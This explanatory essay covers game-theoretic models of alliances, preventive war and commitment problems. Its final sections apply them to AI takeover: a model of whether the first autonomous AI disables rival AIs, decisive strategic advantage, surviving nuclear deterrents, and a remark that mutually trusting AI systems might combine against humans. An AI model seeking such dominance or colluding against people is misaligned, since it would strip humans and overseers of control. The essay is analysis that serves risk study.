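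The 6-3-3 division protects both of the weaker agents. The richest agent can't rob them both, because together they are as powerful as it is. It could offer to help one rob the other, but if it gained anything, it would have more than half of the wealth and could then take everything, so the weaker agent it approached would refuse. If the richest agent gained nothing, it would have no reason to help, and an agent with 3 can't rob another with 3 on its own.

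This arrangement collapses if the richest agent's share rises even from 6 to 6.1, because that agent can then take the rest. *Pillage and property* shows that every stable set contains only finitely many divisions, and Rowat and Kerber proved that three-agent games have at most 15 under fairly natural conditions. Most ways of dividing the wealth are therefore unstable. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (2023) found that when three unequal agents play and power is measured linearly, only special cases have stable divisions that leave everybody with something.

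Power may also depend more on numbers than on wealth. In one game that Rowat and Kerber discuss, any two agents can defeat the third, however rich it is. The stable divisions are the three in which two agents have half each and the third has nothing. If one agent owned everything, the other two would take it, but a coalition that can restrain the strongest agent can usually rob a weak one too.

### When everybody is hostile

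These models treat a coalition as a single force. In *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks* (Zhang, Li and Mei, 2025), each country divides a fixed amount of power between attacking its enemies, helping its friends and protecting itself. Its security is the power it puts into attack and self-protection, plus any help it receives, minus the attacks against it. A country is safe if this total is positive, precarious if it is zero, and in danger if it is negative. Each country wants above all to stay out of danger. After that, it wants as many friends as possible to be out of danger and as many enemies as possible to be precarious or in danger.

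Zhang and colleagues proved that if three or more countries are all enemies, they can't all be safe at once. If one country is more powerful than the rest combined, it is the only safe country in every equilibrium. Otherwise, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody is safe.

With powers of 3, 4 and 5, that equilibrium looks like this.

| Attacker | Against 3 | Against 4 | Against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
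| 3 | – | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | – | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | – |

Each country receives as much force as it sends, so all three are precarious but none is in danger. If the strongest has 8 instead of 5, it can send 3 against one enemy and 4 against the other and have 1 left over. The threshold is the combined power of the other two countries, as in the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin. Below it, the weak survive, but all three countries use their power to hold each other back.

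For any pattern of friendship and hostility, the model has at least one equilibrium in which no country is in danger, even though friends don't help one another. But a different equilibrium may occur. In an example with six countries, whose powers range from 10 to 27, Zhang and colleagues found a second equilibrium in which countries with powers of 17 and 20 are in danger while weaker ones with powers of 10 and 15 are not. A country's safety can therefore depend more on who is hostile to whom than on its rank. The model also lets a country abandon a friend if this helps it protect more friends or weaken more enemies. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated the model with data from the Second World War, it predicted which countries were safe with over 70% accuracy in each year.

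### Siding with the strongest

A weak agent can also side with the strongest instead of opposing it. Political scientists call this *bandwagoning*, and they call joining others against the strongest *balancing*. *War, Politics, and the Rise of Nations* (Wang, 2025) models when each is the better choice, using one superpower and two identical weaker states. In the model, the superpower can fight both weaker states, or ally with one and fight the other. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total force, and allies split what they win equally.

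Let *K* be the superpower's wealth divided by that of one weaker state, after military spending. A weak state prefers to side with the superpower when

(its chance of winning against the superpower) / (its chance of winning beside it) < 2.5 / (2 + 0.5*K*)

The superpower prefers to fight without an ally when

(its chance of winning alone) / (its chance of winning with an ally) > (2*K* + 0.5) / (2*K* + 2)

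If each weak state has a force of 1 and the superpower has 2, the two weak states together would beat the superpower half the time, and the superpower with an ally would win three quarters of the time. Both ratios are then 2/3, and the conditions become *K* < 3.5 for the weak state and *K* < 1.25 for the superpower. The table adds two stronger superpowers.

| Superpower's force | It fights both weak states | It takes one as an ally | The weak states prefer to combine against it |
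|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *K* below 1.25 | *K* from 1.25 to 3.5 | *K* above 3.5 |
| 5 | *K* below 3.5 | *K* from 3.5 to 11 | *K* above 11 |
| 10 | *K* below 7.25 | *K* from 7.25 to 23.5 | *K* above 23.5 |

A rich superpower wants an ally because it has a lot to lose and little to gain from robbing one more poor state. If it is richer still, the weak states would rather combine and rob it. But a strong superpower with less wealth prefers to rob both weak states. At a force of 2 and a *K* of 1, each weak state would willingly side with the superpower, but the superpower attacks them both. Wang suggests the European conquest of the Americas as an example of a world divided in this way.

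If *K* is 2, a superpower with a force of 2 takes an ally, while one with a force of 5 attacks both. So a rise in the superpower's capability can turn an ally into a target even if nobody's wealth changes. Wang calls the points where this happens tipping points, and expects world orders to change suddenly after long periods of stability.

The two sides also have to be able to fight together. Wang includes a factor for how well the superpower and a culturally distant ally combine their forces. If this factor halves their joint strength, a superpower with a force of 2 wants an alliance only when *K* is above 3.5, and a weak state wants one only when *K* is below 2, so they never form one.

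Even when siding with the strongest state works, it protects only one of the weak states, at the other's expense. The protection may also be temporary. Wang's game ends after one war, so the ally keeps its half of the winnings. If the game continued, as it does in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, the superpower would attack its ally next, and a far-sighted weak state would be much less willing to join it. Joining the superpower is therefore safer for a weak state if the superpower will still need it after their common enemy is gone.

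### When peers need the weak

Among three agents with power of 3, 4 and 5, the weakest survives because the agent with 4 needs it to counterbalance the agent with 5. In a group of three unequal agents, all survive if the weakest has at least as much power as the difference between the other two. If the other two have 4 and 5, the weakest needs a power of only 1. It would be far weaker than either of them, but its survival would keep the strongest from outweighing the other two combined.

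If the peers are equal, neither needs the weakest agent, so they remove it. They may do the same if they are slightly unequal but have another reason to feel safe from each other. Suppose defenders have a small advantage, so that removing others requires more than 60% of the total power instead of more than half. If three agents have power 5, 4 and 3, the two strongest are safe from each other even after the weakest is gone, because the agent with 5 has only 56% of the power it shares with the agent with 4. Together they have 75% of the total, so they can remove the agent with 3. The agents with 3 and 4 can't prevent this by removing the strongest first, because they have only 58% between them.

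A weak agent can also be unnecessary to the stronger agents' safety. If an agent with a power of 0.1 joins the agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5, those three can remove it and remain as safe as before. Their distrust of one another therefore does little to protect an agent this weak.

Rivals of similar strength have a selfish reason to protect a weaker agent when no single agent can defeat all the others, the weaker agent's loss would expose one of the rivals to attack, and that rival can prevent the loss. They are more likely to combine against the weaker agent if they can divide its goods and stay balanced, or if they can make promises to each other that both will keep.

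This means better ways of cooperating aren't always good for outsiders. Contracts helped the language models in *CoopEval* cooperate. But if the agents with 4 and 5 could sign a binding contract never to attack each other, they would no longer have a reason to spare the agent with 3. AI systems able to trust each other might combine against humans in this way.

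## Why can a rapid shift in power start a conflict that a steady difference does not?

In the 3-4-5 example, the weakest agent survived because the two stronger ones couldn't bind themselves to spare each other. The same inability to make binding promises can start a war between two agents if one of them is growing stronger. If neither is, even a very unequal pair can usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting.

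### The price of peace

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) starts with two states, A and B, that dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p* (here the chance of winning, not of punishment), and the war destroys a fraction *d* of the territory's value. A can therefore expect *p*(1 − *d*) from a war, and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Before fighting, B can offer A a share of the territory, and A accepts or rejects the offer.

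Suppose *p* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.2. A expects 0.72 from a war, so B can avoid one by conceding 0.72. That leaves B with 0.28, while fighting would give it 0.08 on average. The difference of 0.2 is what the war would have destroyed, and B keeps all of it because B makes the offer. If A could make a final demand instead, it would ask for 0.92 and leave B with 0.08. If *p* rises to 0.99, the range of possible deals shifts in A's favour, giving A between 0.792 and 0.992, but remains 0.2 wide.

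A large, steady difference in power therefore tends to bring peace, though on poor terms for the weaker side. The weaker side may not need to make a new concession. If A already holds 0.8 of the territory, it has no reason to attack, although it would win nine times out of ten. A threatens war only when it holds less than it could expect to gain by fighting, and if power stays the same, one concession is enough to make up the difference.

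Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight when a deal would leave both better off. Both sides know beforehand that a war will bring losses, so they have a reason to agree on something like its expected result instead. Fearon argued that several popular explanations miss this point. The lack of a world government explains why nobody stops one state from attacking another, but not why both pass up a better deal. Fear of a rising power doesn't explain this either, because a rising state has every reason to offer concessions while it is still weak.

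Fearon found two explanations that answer the question. States may hide or misrepresent their strength and willingness to fight, or they may be unable to commit to a deal. He considered a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, logically possible but less convincing. Powell argues that this third explanation is itself a commitment problem. Two states could settle who owns an indivisible prize by drawing lots, with the odds matching their chances in a war, if each could trust the other to accept the result.

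### A promise that the growing side won't keep

Now suppose the territory yields 1 unit in each of two periods. The winner of a war in the first period gets both units, minus the 20% that the war destroys. A would win a war 90% of the time in the first period but only 20% of the time in the second, because B is growing so fast.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If it waits, B can give it at most the whole unit in the first period. In the second period, B could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from a war and won't accept less, so A can get at most 0.36. Waiting is worth at most 1.36, so A attacks.

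B can expect only 0.16 from the war, so it would gladly promise A 1.5 of the 2 units, and A would accept if it believed the promise. But keeping the promise would leave B with 0.5 in the second period, when it could get 0.64 by fighting. A can see this in advance, so it doesn't believe the promise. The deal fails even though both sides prefer it to war and neither is mistaken about anything.

The general condition takes only a few steps. Let *T* be everything there is to divide, *u* what A can secure by fighting now, *v*₁ what B can secure by fighting now, and *v*₂ what B will be able to secure by fighting in the next period. If A waits, it can't get more than *T* − *v*₂, so it attacks if

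*u* > *T* − *v*₂

Adding *v*₂ to both sides and then subtracting *u* and *v*₁ gives

*v*₂ − *v*₁ > *T* − (*u* + *v*₁)

The left side is the growth in what B can secure by force. The right side is what peace saves, which is everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could expect from fighting now. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) proved a version of this condition for a broad class of two-player games in which the situation changes over time. When it holds, the players can't avoid waste in equilibrium. In the example, what B can secure by force rises by 0.48 (from 0.16 to 0.64), while peace saves only 0.4. If A's chance of winning fell to 40% instead of 20%, the rise would be 0.32 and peace would be possible.

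If A's chance stays at 90%, B can secure 0.16 by fighting now but only 0.08 by fighting later, when there is less left to win. The left side of the condition is then negative, while the right side is positive because war always destroys something. Powell shows that a game that never changes can't meet the condition. Rowena and Colin could therefore keep the peace as long as they were patient enough, because neither ever became stronger.

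A temporary weakness in the stronger side can be just as dangerous as growth in the weaker one. Powell discusses Fearon's model of civil war, in which a usually strong government is sometimes temporarily weak. The government would like to buy off rebels with years of regional autonomy, but it will probably be strong again next year and take the autonomy back, so the rebels, who are the weaker party, start a war while they can. Powell found the same structure in models of coups, where a new democratic government can't credibly promise the rich that taxes will stay low once the danger of a coup has passed.

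### How large a shift is too large?

In the two-period example, B could hand over half of everything at once, so it took a very large shift to start a war. In a long relationship, one period's concessions are small compared with the future, and smaller shifts are enough. Let Δ be the fall in A's chance of winning from one period to the next, after which power stays constant. If both sides care about the future nearly as much as the present, Powell's condition becomes

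Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, or Δ > *d*/(1 − *d*)

| Share of the total that war destroys | Fall in A's chance of winning that starts a war |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | more than 11 points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
| 33% | more than 50 points |
| 50% | no fall is large enough |

With *d* at 0.2, A can expect 0.72 per period from fighting while its chance of winning is still 90%. If that chance is about to fall to 60%, B will soon be able to claim at least 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, leaving A with at most 0.68. A therefore attacks, even though it would still be the stronger side after the shift, because it would lose more by bargaining later from a weaker position than by fighting now.

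Patience made restraint possible in Rowena's game, but it gives the declining side a reason to fight when power is shifting. In this example, A attacks only if it values each period at more than 87.5% of the one before. If A cared less about the future, it would take everything B could offer today and accept worse terms later.

A steady difference can also lead to conflict if it is expensive to maintain. Suppose A holds 0.9 of the territory but has to spend 0.25 every period on forces to deter B. Peace is then worth 0.65 to A, less than the 0.72 it could expect from eliminating B and disarming. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower feared that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union would "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship.

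### Preventive and preemptive attacks

An attack by a declining state on a rising one is a *preventive* war. In a *preemptive* attack, a state expects the other side to attack very soon and strikes first. The philosopher Michael Walzer thought that a preemptive attack could count as self-defence but a preventive one couldn't, because a state that is able to attack may not intend to.

Powell showed that the two share a mechanism. Take two equal states, each of which would win 65% of the time if it struck first and 35% if it waited to be hit. With *d* at 0.2, each can expect 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 from striking first. No division of 1 gives both of them 0.52, so neither can safely leave the other alone. If *f* is what striking first adds to a state's chance of winning (here 0.15), this happens when

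2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*

In some crises, neither side is growing stronger, but each gives the other an advantage by continuing to talk. These crises can be easier to defuse than one side's long-term rise in power, because the two sides can pull their forces apart. On 30 July 1914, the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw 10 kilometres from the German border, although General Joffre later reversed the order.

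Concessions can also shift power if they include something like a mountain pass or the Golan Heights. In a later model by Fearon, which Powell re-examines, a weaker state gives ground one step at a time and never fights if each concession changes its odds of winning a war only slightly. It does this even though each concession weakens it and leads to further demands. It resists when a single step would change the odds abruptly. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fixed share of the benefits, the state fights only if the change is about as large as the minimum in the table above. A weak agent may therefore lose a great deal in small steps that it would have fought to keep if the strong agent had demanded it all at once.

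### Testing the argument on people

Some historical evidence suggests that shifts in power cause wars. The political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 modern cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and counted 12 that ended in war. But much else changes when one state overtakes another, so it is hard to tell how many of these wars came from a commitment problem.

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) isolated the problem in an experiment with 470 students in Nanjing. In each of two stages, a rising player proposed how to divide 10 tokens with a declining player, who either accepted or fought. A fight at either stage cancelled all earlier divisions, cost each player 5 tokens, and gave the winner a prize of 20. In the baseline version, the declining player's chance of winning a fight fell from 80% in the first stage to 30% in the second. The rising player couldn't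 start a fight, so the declining player risked getting poor terms later but not being attacked.

Measure everything in units of one stage's 10 tokens. If *P* is the declining player's chance of winning at the first stage and *C* is the cost of fighting, an immediate fight is worth 2*P* − *C*. Waiting is worth at most 1. By the second stage, a fight would be worth only 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, so a declining player who has already accepted more than that won't risk it, and the rising player can get away with offering nothing. Theory therefore predicts war when

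2*P* − *C* > 1

In the baseline, 2*P* − *C* is 1.1. The declining player expects 11 tokens from fighting and at most 10 from waiting. The rising player expects to lose 1 token in a fight. If the rising player could make a binding promise, it could offer the declining player 11 tokens over the two stages and keep 9.

| Version | Declining player's expected tokens from fighting at once | Prediction | Fights at the first stage | Fights after an offer of all 10 tokens |
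|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11 | War | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Smaller shift (from 70% instead of 80%) | 9 | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Binding promises | 11 | Peace | 44.3% | – |
| Chat before each game | 11 | War | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same partner for all 20 games | 11 | War | 37.4% | 32.5% |
| High cost of fighting (9 tokens) | 7 | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Low cost of fighting (1 token) | 15 | War | 71.8% | 65.2% |

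Smaller shifts, binding promises and higher costs all reduced fighting compared with the baseline, as the theory predicts. But the theory predicts a fight in every game or in none, and actual behaviour was far from that. People fought in 41% of the games with a smaller shift, where the theory predicts no fighting. When they could chat, they fought in only 29% of games, although chatting did not change the payoffs.

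Some of the fighting in the "peace" versions came from low offers. With the smaller shift, an offer of 9 tokens should have been enough, but about half of the offers were lower. In the baseline, more than half of the declining players who were offered all 10 tokens took them rather than fight for an expected 11. They may have disliked the risk or thought it fair to end up with half of the 20 tokens. Any concern for fairness was limited, though, since most of those offered 10 tokens still fought when fighting cost little.

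The players' other choices fit the commitment problem fairly well. Rising players who reached the second stage offered an average of only 0.47 tokens there in the baseline. They could also announce a second-stage offer in advance, but declining players ignored these announcements unless they were binding. Binding promises helped less than they could have, because rising players still offered fewer than the necessary 11 tokens in 42% of games. The conflict rate was 32% when they offered at least 11 and 60% when they offered less. With binding promises, declining players earned an average of 11.8 tokens instead of 10.2, while rising players earned no more than they did without them.

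It is less clear why chat worked. Many pairs seem to have agreed on 5 tokens each at both stages. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 only 31% of the time when they could chat, compared with 66% in the baseline, so conversation may have created a trust that announcements alone didn't. Abbink and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Dustin Tingley, in which preventive wars were more common when the future mattered more to the players, as the theory predicts. Players in the Nanjing experiment earned only about $10 on average, so their choices are weak evidence of how leaders would act with a country at stake.

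### Slow shifts

Powell doubted that differences in economic growth change military power fast enough to start wars in this way. Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) argues that slow shifts can also start wars if they last.

In the same long relationship, with *d* at 0.2, suppose A's chance of winning falls from 90% to 30% over six periods, 10 points at a time, and A values each period at 95% of the one before. No single step comes close to 25 points. Even if B conceded everything during the decline, it could claim at least 0.56 in every period afterward. Averaged over time, with later periods counting for less, peace is therefore worth at most 0.59 to A, while an immediate war is worth 0.72. If the same decline takes 30 periods, peace can be worth as much as 0.85, and A does better to wait.

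Whether a shift counts as rapid therefore depends on how far into the future the declining side looks. A shift that meets Powell's condition in a single period is enough to cause a war, but one that never meets it may still cause one.

### When the rising side holds itself back

B could also avoid war by growing less. If A's chance of winning is about to fall from 90% to 60%, A attacks. But if B limits its growth so that A's chance falls only to 70%, B can credibly leave A with up to 0.76, more than the 0.72 that A expects from war. B then keeps at least 0.24, compared with the 0.08 it would expect from war.

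Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proved that war never occurs in a two-period model if the states can bargain over the sources of their power as well as the territory, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been. Chadefaux gives several historical examples. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of France's navy to two thirds the size of Britain's, to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States gave up part of its growing naval strength and scrapped ships that it had already built or begun. Many more cases may have left no trace, because a state that expects a build-up to cause trouble may never begin it.

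Such restraint is harder when a capability can't be limited by degrees. A state either has its first nuclear weapon or doesn't, so it may have to choose between conceding too little to reassure its rival and conceding so much that it leaves itself exposed. Restraint can also be harder when the same assets provide both power and prosperity. China, for example, might not be willing to slow its economy to reassure its neighbours. Chadefaux shows that war can occur in this case if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does, because the rising side won't give up enough today for later gains.

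A third agent makes the bargain worse for B. If B reduces its forces to reassure C, which is declining, B also becomes weaker against A, so it may prefer to fight C. The more neighbours B has, the more it loses by disarming to reassure one of them. Leaders may also face a backlash at home for promising to limit their forces. In 1930, Japan's prime minister Hamaguchi was the target of an assassination attempt after he signed another naval agreement. Even a leader who keeps such a promise can't guarantee that the next leader will.

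Chadefaux's solution also works only if the weaker position can't be quickly reversed. A fleet takes years to rebuild, so scrapping it is a fairly convincing concession. A promise to pause a project that could restart overnight is much more like the announcements that the students in Nanjing ignored.

### Growth that the other side can't see

Many sudden shifts in military power begin with a decision to build something. If A can see B start building and would attack in response, B is better off not starting, so neither the shift nor the war happens. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that the danger comes mainly from build-ups that the other side can't reliably observe. B may then risk a secret project, and A may attack even when B has no project. Their main example was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

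The more A currently receives, the more suspicion it will tolerate before attacking. Suppose a secret project would cut A's chance of winning from 90% to 60%, so that A could get at most 0.68 per period afterwards, and A again expects 0.72 from attacking now. If A currently receives 0.73, it should attack once it thinks the project is more than 20% likely to exist. If it receives 0.92, it should wait until it is more than 83% sure. A weak agent that can't prove it has no such project may therefore have to accept even worse terms to avoid being attacked.

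### Not knowing who is stronger

Uncertainty about strength can cause a war even when neither side is getting stronger. In the earlier example of a single territory worth 1, suppose B doesn't know whether A's chance of winning is 50% or 90%. A will accept 0.4 if it is weak, but if it is strong it will fight unless offered at least 0.72. B can offer 0.72 and be sure of keeping 0.28. Or it can offer 0.4, which leaves it 0.6 if A is weak but an expected 0.08 if A is strong and fights. If B thinks the two are equally likely, the low offer is worth 0.34 on average, so B makes it and accepts a 50% risk of war. The low offer is better on average unless B thinks A is more than about 62% likely to be strong.

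A can't convince B that it is strong just by saying so, because a weak A would say the same. A strong state may also have a reason to hide its strength if revealing its plans would help the enemy prepare. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win and refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once, partly because Japanese intelligence knew much more about Russian weaknesses than the Russians realized.

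Powell thinks this kind of explanation works better for the start of a war than for a long one, since each side should learn how strong the other is over years of fighting. It also fits some famous cases badly. In the late 1930s, Britain was uncertain what Hitler wanted and made concessions to find out. As it learned more, it became more certain that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him, and war became more likely.

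A rapid shift can cause both problems at once, because estimates of strength go out of date just as the declining side begins to fear its future weakness. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both add to the risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, and that commitment problems matter more. Inspections could correct a mistaken belief that a rival was about to pull ahead, but if the belief was true, they would confirm that the declining side had little time left to act.

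## How large a lead frees an agent from fear of the others?

In the coalition models, the strongest agent could safely attack once it had more power than all the others combined. But people usually measure a lead in AI in months, not units of power. *Lead time* is how long the second agent needs to reach the first agent's current level. Whether a three-month lead is trivial or overwhelming depends on what the leader can do to its rivals in three months, and on how quickly they can protect themselves.

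### A race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of this race to ask whether the first AI system that can plan and seek power on its own will disable the second. If it does, the outcome is *unipolar*, meaning one agent dominates. If several agents remain able to resist one another, the outcome is *multipolar*.

Their Lag-Attack-Defense model has four quantities, all measured in time.

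- *Takeoff time* runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is acting on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- *Lag time* is the leader's lead time, measured from the start of its takeoff to the start of the follower's.
- *Attack time* is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- *Defence time* is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

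An attack is anything that permanently disempowers an agent with no defence in place. A finished defence always works and an unfinished one never does. The leader therefore wins if

takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels, leaving

lag time + defence time > attack time

If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, the critical lag is 27 days. The table counts days from the end of the leader's takeoff.

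| Lag | Follower's defence is ready | Leader can attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | Day 18 | Day 30 | Multipolar |
| 26 days | Day 29 | Day 30 | Multipolar |
| 28 days | Day 31 | Day 30 | Unipolar |
| 60 days | Day 63 | Day 30 | Unipolar |

A follower that lags by 60 days is still in takeoff when the attack comes, so a quicker defence wouldn't save it. If a defence takes longer than an attack, any lead is enough.

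Nobody knows these times to the day, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as random. With an average lag of 15 days and standard deviations of 3 days for the lag, 3 for the attack and 1 for the defence, the chance of a unipolar outcome is about 0.3%. With an average lag of 60 days, it is close to 100%. These probabilities are so extreme only because the assumed uncertainty is small. If the lag and the attack time each had a standard deviation of 15 days, the chance would be 29% with the 15-day lag and 94% with the 60-day lag.

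The critical lag also shrinks as AI systems get faster. If both sides could act ten times as fast, an attack would take 3 days and a defence 0.3, so a lead of 2.7 days would be enough to win. A 15-day lag, harmless before, would then be fatal to the follower. Slowing everybody down has the opposite effect. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader narrowly wins. If scarce resources make both take 50% longer, the follower is ready 24 days before the attack.

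Defence may well take longer than attack, at least in cyber conflict. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The attacker's flaw has a 99% chance of being one the defender hasn't fixed. The defender gains the advantage only by finding nearly all the flaws, which is more realistic when both sides invest heavily. Even then, users remain exposed until they install the fixes. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, the AI model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received them. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

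### Does a slow takeoff help the follower?

The length of takeoff makes no difference in the model, because a ten-year takeoff gives the follower ten years to prepare but gives the leader just as long. This argument requires takeoff to take equally long for both. If the follower's developers spent 20 extra days on safety, a 15-day lag would work like a 35-day lag and the leader would win. If the leader's developers spent those 20 days instead, the follower would finish takeoff five days before the leader.

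The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the shape of takeoff matters too. In an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to a crossover point, after which it improves much faster, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover point. A constant six-month lag can therefore produce an enormous difference in capability.

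In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the shape of takeoff has no effect, because a completed defence stops any attacker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that it would matter if the chance of success depended on relative capability, as Bostrom assumes, and they leave open which assumption is better. Bostrom's seems more realistic for most conflicts. A patched computer may resist an attacker of any skill, but few defences work as well against a superintelligence as against an equal.

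### When the leader can choose

In the simplest version, the leader attacks as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it weigh its options. If *V* is the value of victory, *N* the value of not attacking and *F* the value of a failed attack, the leader attacks when its chance of success is greater than

(*N* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*)

Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader and sharing the world is worth 50.

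| Value of a failed attack | Chance of success at which the leader attacks |
|---|---|
| 50 | any chance at all |
| 45 | above 9% |
| 0 | above 50% |
| −400 | above 90% |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders to attack in most cases unless failure would do them great harm. They also expect followers to defend themselves even when the odds are poor, since an undefended agent may lose everything.

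The follower could attack first, but its attack has to succeed before the leader finishes a defence. With a 30-day attack and a 3-day defence, the follower's attack can't succeed at any lag if the leader defends itself. An AI that doesn't know whether it is the leader or the follower therefore has a reason to defend itself instead of attacking. Not knowing one's position also encourages restraint in Gallice and Monzón's line of contributors.

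Additional rivals also help deter the leader, because it has to disable each one before that rival's defence is ready. If an attack takes 30 days and three followers lag the leader by 15, 40 and 60 days, the leader can disable the last two but not the first. It may also have to divide its resources. If attacking all three took 90 days, all of them would be ready in time. The lead over the closest rival therefore matters most.

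In this model, hiding one's capabilities tends to prevent attacks, because a leader unsure of success may hold back. But in Powell's bargaining models, uncertainty about strength can cause war. The results differ because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the two AIs can't bargain, so better information can't help them find a deal. They defend this assumption by arguing that a leader could accept a follower's concessions and attack anyway. They think a multipolar outcome would be more likely if trade were valuable enough for the leader to keep its word.

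The model also assumes that the conflict has a single round and that one successful defence can end it permanently, but a real leader could try again with a better attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't recommend applying the model to a conflict between AIs and humanity, because humans have no takeoff time and such a conflict would be more like a conventional war.

### Decisive strategic advantage

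Bostrom called a lead like the one in his example a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough for one agent to defeat or control all others. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the leader has this advantage if its attack would come before every rival's defence.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, distinguishes a *decisive* strategic advantage from an *overwhelming* one, which lets the leader achieve its aims with negligible losses. The distinction matters because an agent that is certain to win can still have a reason not to fight. Suppose A would surely defeat B but would use up 5 units of resources doing so. If controlling B is worth only 3 units more to A than trading with it, A leaves B alone. Delaney's examples of the harm a winner might suffer include lost trade, distraction from very rapid economic growth, and the risk that a few surviving nuclear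 weapons would hit its cities.

Delaney also argues that a decisive advantage depends on the gap in capability between rivals, not on reaching a particular level. If the United States built superintelligence a week before China, and Chinese systems always remained nearly as good, China probably wouldn't lose its independence.

### Would nuclear retaliation survive?

A state with nuclear weapons can punish an attack without having its own superintelligence. Although its arsenal can't stop a cyberattack, nuclear retaliation can make a failed attack disastrous for the leader. To escape this threat, the leader would have to disable nearly every weapon before the state could launch any.

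Suppose a state has 200 warheads, and a first strike has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number surviving | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

Delaney expects even an early superintelligence to struggle with this. States can keep nuclear command systems physically separate from other networks, which protects them from many cyberattacks. An attacker might try to jam missile launchers with small explosive drones, but Delaney thinks this could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. The attacker would also have to finish its preparations before the other side noticed them.

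Submarines are especially hard to eliminate. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the security researcher Sam Winter-Levy pointed out that an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean for fairly small objects that can stay submerged for months. Radar is little use because seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic signals, so searchers mostly have to listen for submarines. Better AI could help them interpret what they hear, but it can't stop seawater from blocking radar.

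The opposing case starts with the table's assumption that each warhead survives or fails independently. A flaw in a shared command system could disable all 200 warheads at once, however well each was hidden. Missile defences could also stop some of the survivors. If a strike destroyed 95% of the warheads and interceptors stopped 90% of the rest, one would get through on average, and there would be a 37% chance that none did.

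In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worry that an AI breakthrough could prevent the United States from responding to an attack. Their main concern is that if an adversary's AI found a weakness in a submarine or warhead, the United States might not be able to fix it in time. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the Navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade.

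They suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery could defeat them all, but they admit that this could start an arms race. They also point out that retaliation requires knowing whom to punish, and a slow-acting biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack might leave no clear evidence of who was responsible.

The threat of nuclear retaliation seems likely to survive a lead of a few months, because a leader would probably have to build and test a great deal of equipment to find submarines or intercept missiles. It is much less clear that today's arsenals would survive a large lead that lasted a decade. Even with a secure arsenal, a state can credibly threaten nuclear war over its survival but probably not over each lost market or contract. A leader could therefore gain a great deal in small steps, as in Fearon's model of gradual concessions. Companies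 and most states have no nuclear weapons.

### What else can deny a leader its advantage?

Rivals may notice the leader pulling ahead, and Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months or years would probably give them time to respond. A faster one might catch them unprepared, while a slower one might never produce a decisive lead. Warning helps most if the follower can prepare a defence before its own AI is ready. In the example with a 3-day defence, speeding up the AI's defence alone could raise the critical lag from 27 days to at most 30. But if human engineers had already fixed the important vulnerabilities, the follower would be safe at any lag. For this reason, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest using AI to find and patch vulnerabilities automatically.

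The leader may also depend on others for goods it can't yet make. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that AIs with different strengths could gain from trade and punish a failed attack with sanctions. D had the same leverage over C when C needed D's help. This leverage lasts only while the leader depends on others, so an AI that learned to make its own chips and energy would have much less to fear from sanctions.

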